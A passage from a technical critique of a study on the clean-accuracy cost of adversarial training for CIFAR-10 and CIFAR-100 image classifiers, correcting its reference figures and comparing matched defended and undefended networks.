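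The references labelled "no extra data" have a different fault, because at least the CIFAR-100 one appears to come from a model that used extra data. According to Bunzel, leaving out entries that used extra data doesn't change the best accuracy on either dataset. But the CIFAR-100 figure of 96.08% is exactly what *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) reports for a large network first trained on ImageNet and a huge collection of unlabelled photographs. The paper's best results without extra data were 98.6% on CIFAR-10 and 89.7% on CIFAR-100. Against those, the mean losses would be 11.1 and 23.1 points instead of 12.0 and 29.5.

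Their pre-trained network also reached 99.70% on CIFAR-10, so 99.50% isn't the best undefended result either. Bunzel notes that the leaderboards had been trimmed and that the flag for extra data may be unreliable.

The study's other mistakes affect the gaps less. It names the MeanSparse version of the leading CIFAR-10 network as the most robust model, with 75.28%, but that version's best known robust accuracy is 73.10%, lower than the original network's. The two have almost the same clean accuracy, so correcting this hardly changes the stated loss. The study also attributes the smallest CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ loss, 4.27 points, to MixedNUTS instead of the adaptive smoothing mixture.

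Some of the figure captions contradict the tables, which agree with the leaderboard. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any defended CIFAR-10 model, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. Another gives a range of 79–95% for CIFAR-100, where the mean in the tables is 66.61%.

### Why the same architecture is not enough

Even when the architectures match exactly, the measured loss in clean accuracy can vary widely, because an undefended network's accuracy depends on its training. The table shows published accuracies for the undefended WideResNet-28-10. Each loss is the gap between that accuracy and the clean accuracy of the defended version from Wang and colleagues, which is 92.44% on CIFAR-10 and 72.58% on CIFAR-100.

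| Source and training | CIFAR-10 | Loss | CIFAR-100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | 94.78% | 2.3 | – | – |
| Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 200 epochs | 96.00% | 3.6 | 80.75% | 8.2 |
| Foret and colleagues, basic augmentation, 200 epochs | 96.5% | 4.1 | 81.2% | 8.6 |
| Foret and colleagues, AutoAugment, 200 epochs | 97.7% | 5.3 | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| Foret and colleagues, AutoAugment and SAM, 1,800 epochs | 98.4% | 6.0 | 87.2% | 14.6 |

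Basic augmentation means flipping images and shifting them by a few pixels. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to find parameters whose neighbours also give a low loss. At each step, it finds the small change to the parameters that raises the loss most, then updates the network using the gradient at that point. Adversarial training involves a similar min-max problem, but applies the worst-case change to the image instead of the parameters.

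Small networks show the same effect. Bunzel's reference accuracy for an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 93.02%, but *Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), a later paper on variants of SAM, reports 96.34%. One defended ResNet-18 on RobustBench has 85.71% clean accuracy, which is 7.31 points below the first figure and 10.63 below the second.

A fair comparison therefore has to match more than the architecture. The training images matter most when the defended network was trained on extra ones. None of the undefended networks in the table were trained on synthetic images, so the 3.56-point loss may be an underestimate.

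In the experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, the TRADES network trained with extra photographs was 5.5 points less accurate than an ordinary network trained without them, and 6.7 points less accurate than an ordinary network trained with them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* found that, on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance.

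Training length is harder to match. The defended network trained for 2,400 epochs and the undefended one from Zagoruyko and Komodakis for 200. Even with the same number of steps, the defended network would use far more computation because each of its steps includes an attack. Foret and colleagues had a similar problem because a SAM step needs two gradient computations. They let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs as SAM and reported the better of its results.

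In their experiments, longer training alone rarely helped an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. With AutoAugment, its CIFAR-100 accuracy was 84.2% after 200 epochs and 83.9% after 1,800. With SAM, it rose from 86.4% to 87.2%. A researcher who matched only the number of epochs would therefore find a different accuracy gap between defended and undefended models depending on the optimiser.

Both networks should also use the same augmentation, and researchers should tune both equally hard. Copying every setting from the defended network could be unfair to the undefended one, because the best settings for resisting attacks may not be the best for ordinary accuracy.

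### Networks trained with and without a defence

Several papers report both versions of a network from the same set of experiments, which avoids most of these problems. All the pairs below are on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 pair comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), and the most recent pair comes from *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), which repeats some of the 2019 paper's experiments.

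| Experiment | Extra photographs for both | Undefended | Defended | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2017, ℓ∞ | No | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 |
| *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* | No | 94.1% | 87.8% | 6.3 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, TRADES, ℓ∞ | Yes | 96.4% | 89.7% | 6.7 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, Madry method, ℓ∞ | Yes | 96.4% | 91.8% | 4.6 |
| *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ℓ2 | No | 95.25% | 90.83% | 4.4 |

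The ℓ∞ losses are mostly a little smaller than Bunzel's matched mean of 7.59 points, and the ℓ2 loss is close to the 4.04 points for exact matches. The CIFAR-10 averages in *VanillaBench* therefore seem about right for older training methods, despite the faults in individual references.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the source of the extra photographs, gives the same 6.7-point loss as the TRADES row.

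The 2026 pair is useful only for comparing clean accuracy. The defended network's reported robust accuracy of 61.6% at 8/255 is higher than that of any RobustBench model trained on the CIFAR-10 images alone, so the attack used to measure it was probably weak.

The accuracy loss in a matched pair also tends to shrink as the training set grows. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* found this with WideResNet-40-2s trained for 200 epochs on between 1,250 and all 50,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, at budgets of 1/255 to 4/255. With only about 100 images, the defended network could be slightly more accurate.

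Training on attacked images can also raise clean accuracy if the network treats clean and attacked images differently. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trained networks on both kinds of image, with a small set of parameters that switches between a clean mode and a robust one. In clean mode, accuracy reached 97.07% on CIFAR-10 and 81.27% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.63% and 79.21% for ordinary training of the same architecture. These gains don't apply to the robust mode, so a user would need to know which images had been attacked to benefit from both modes.
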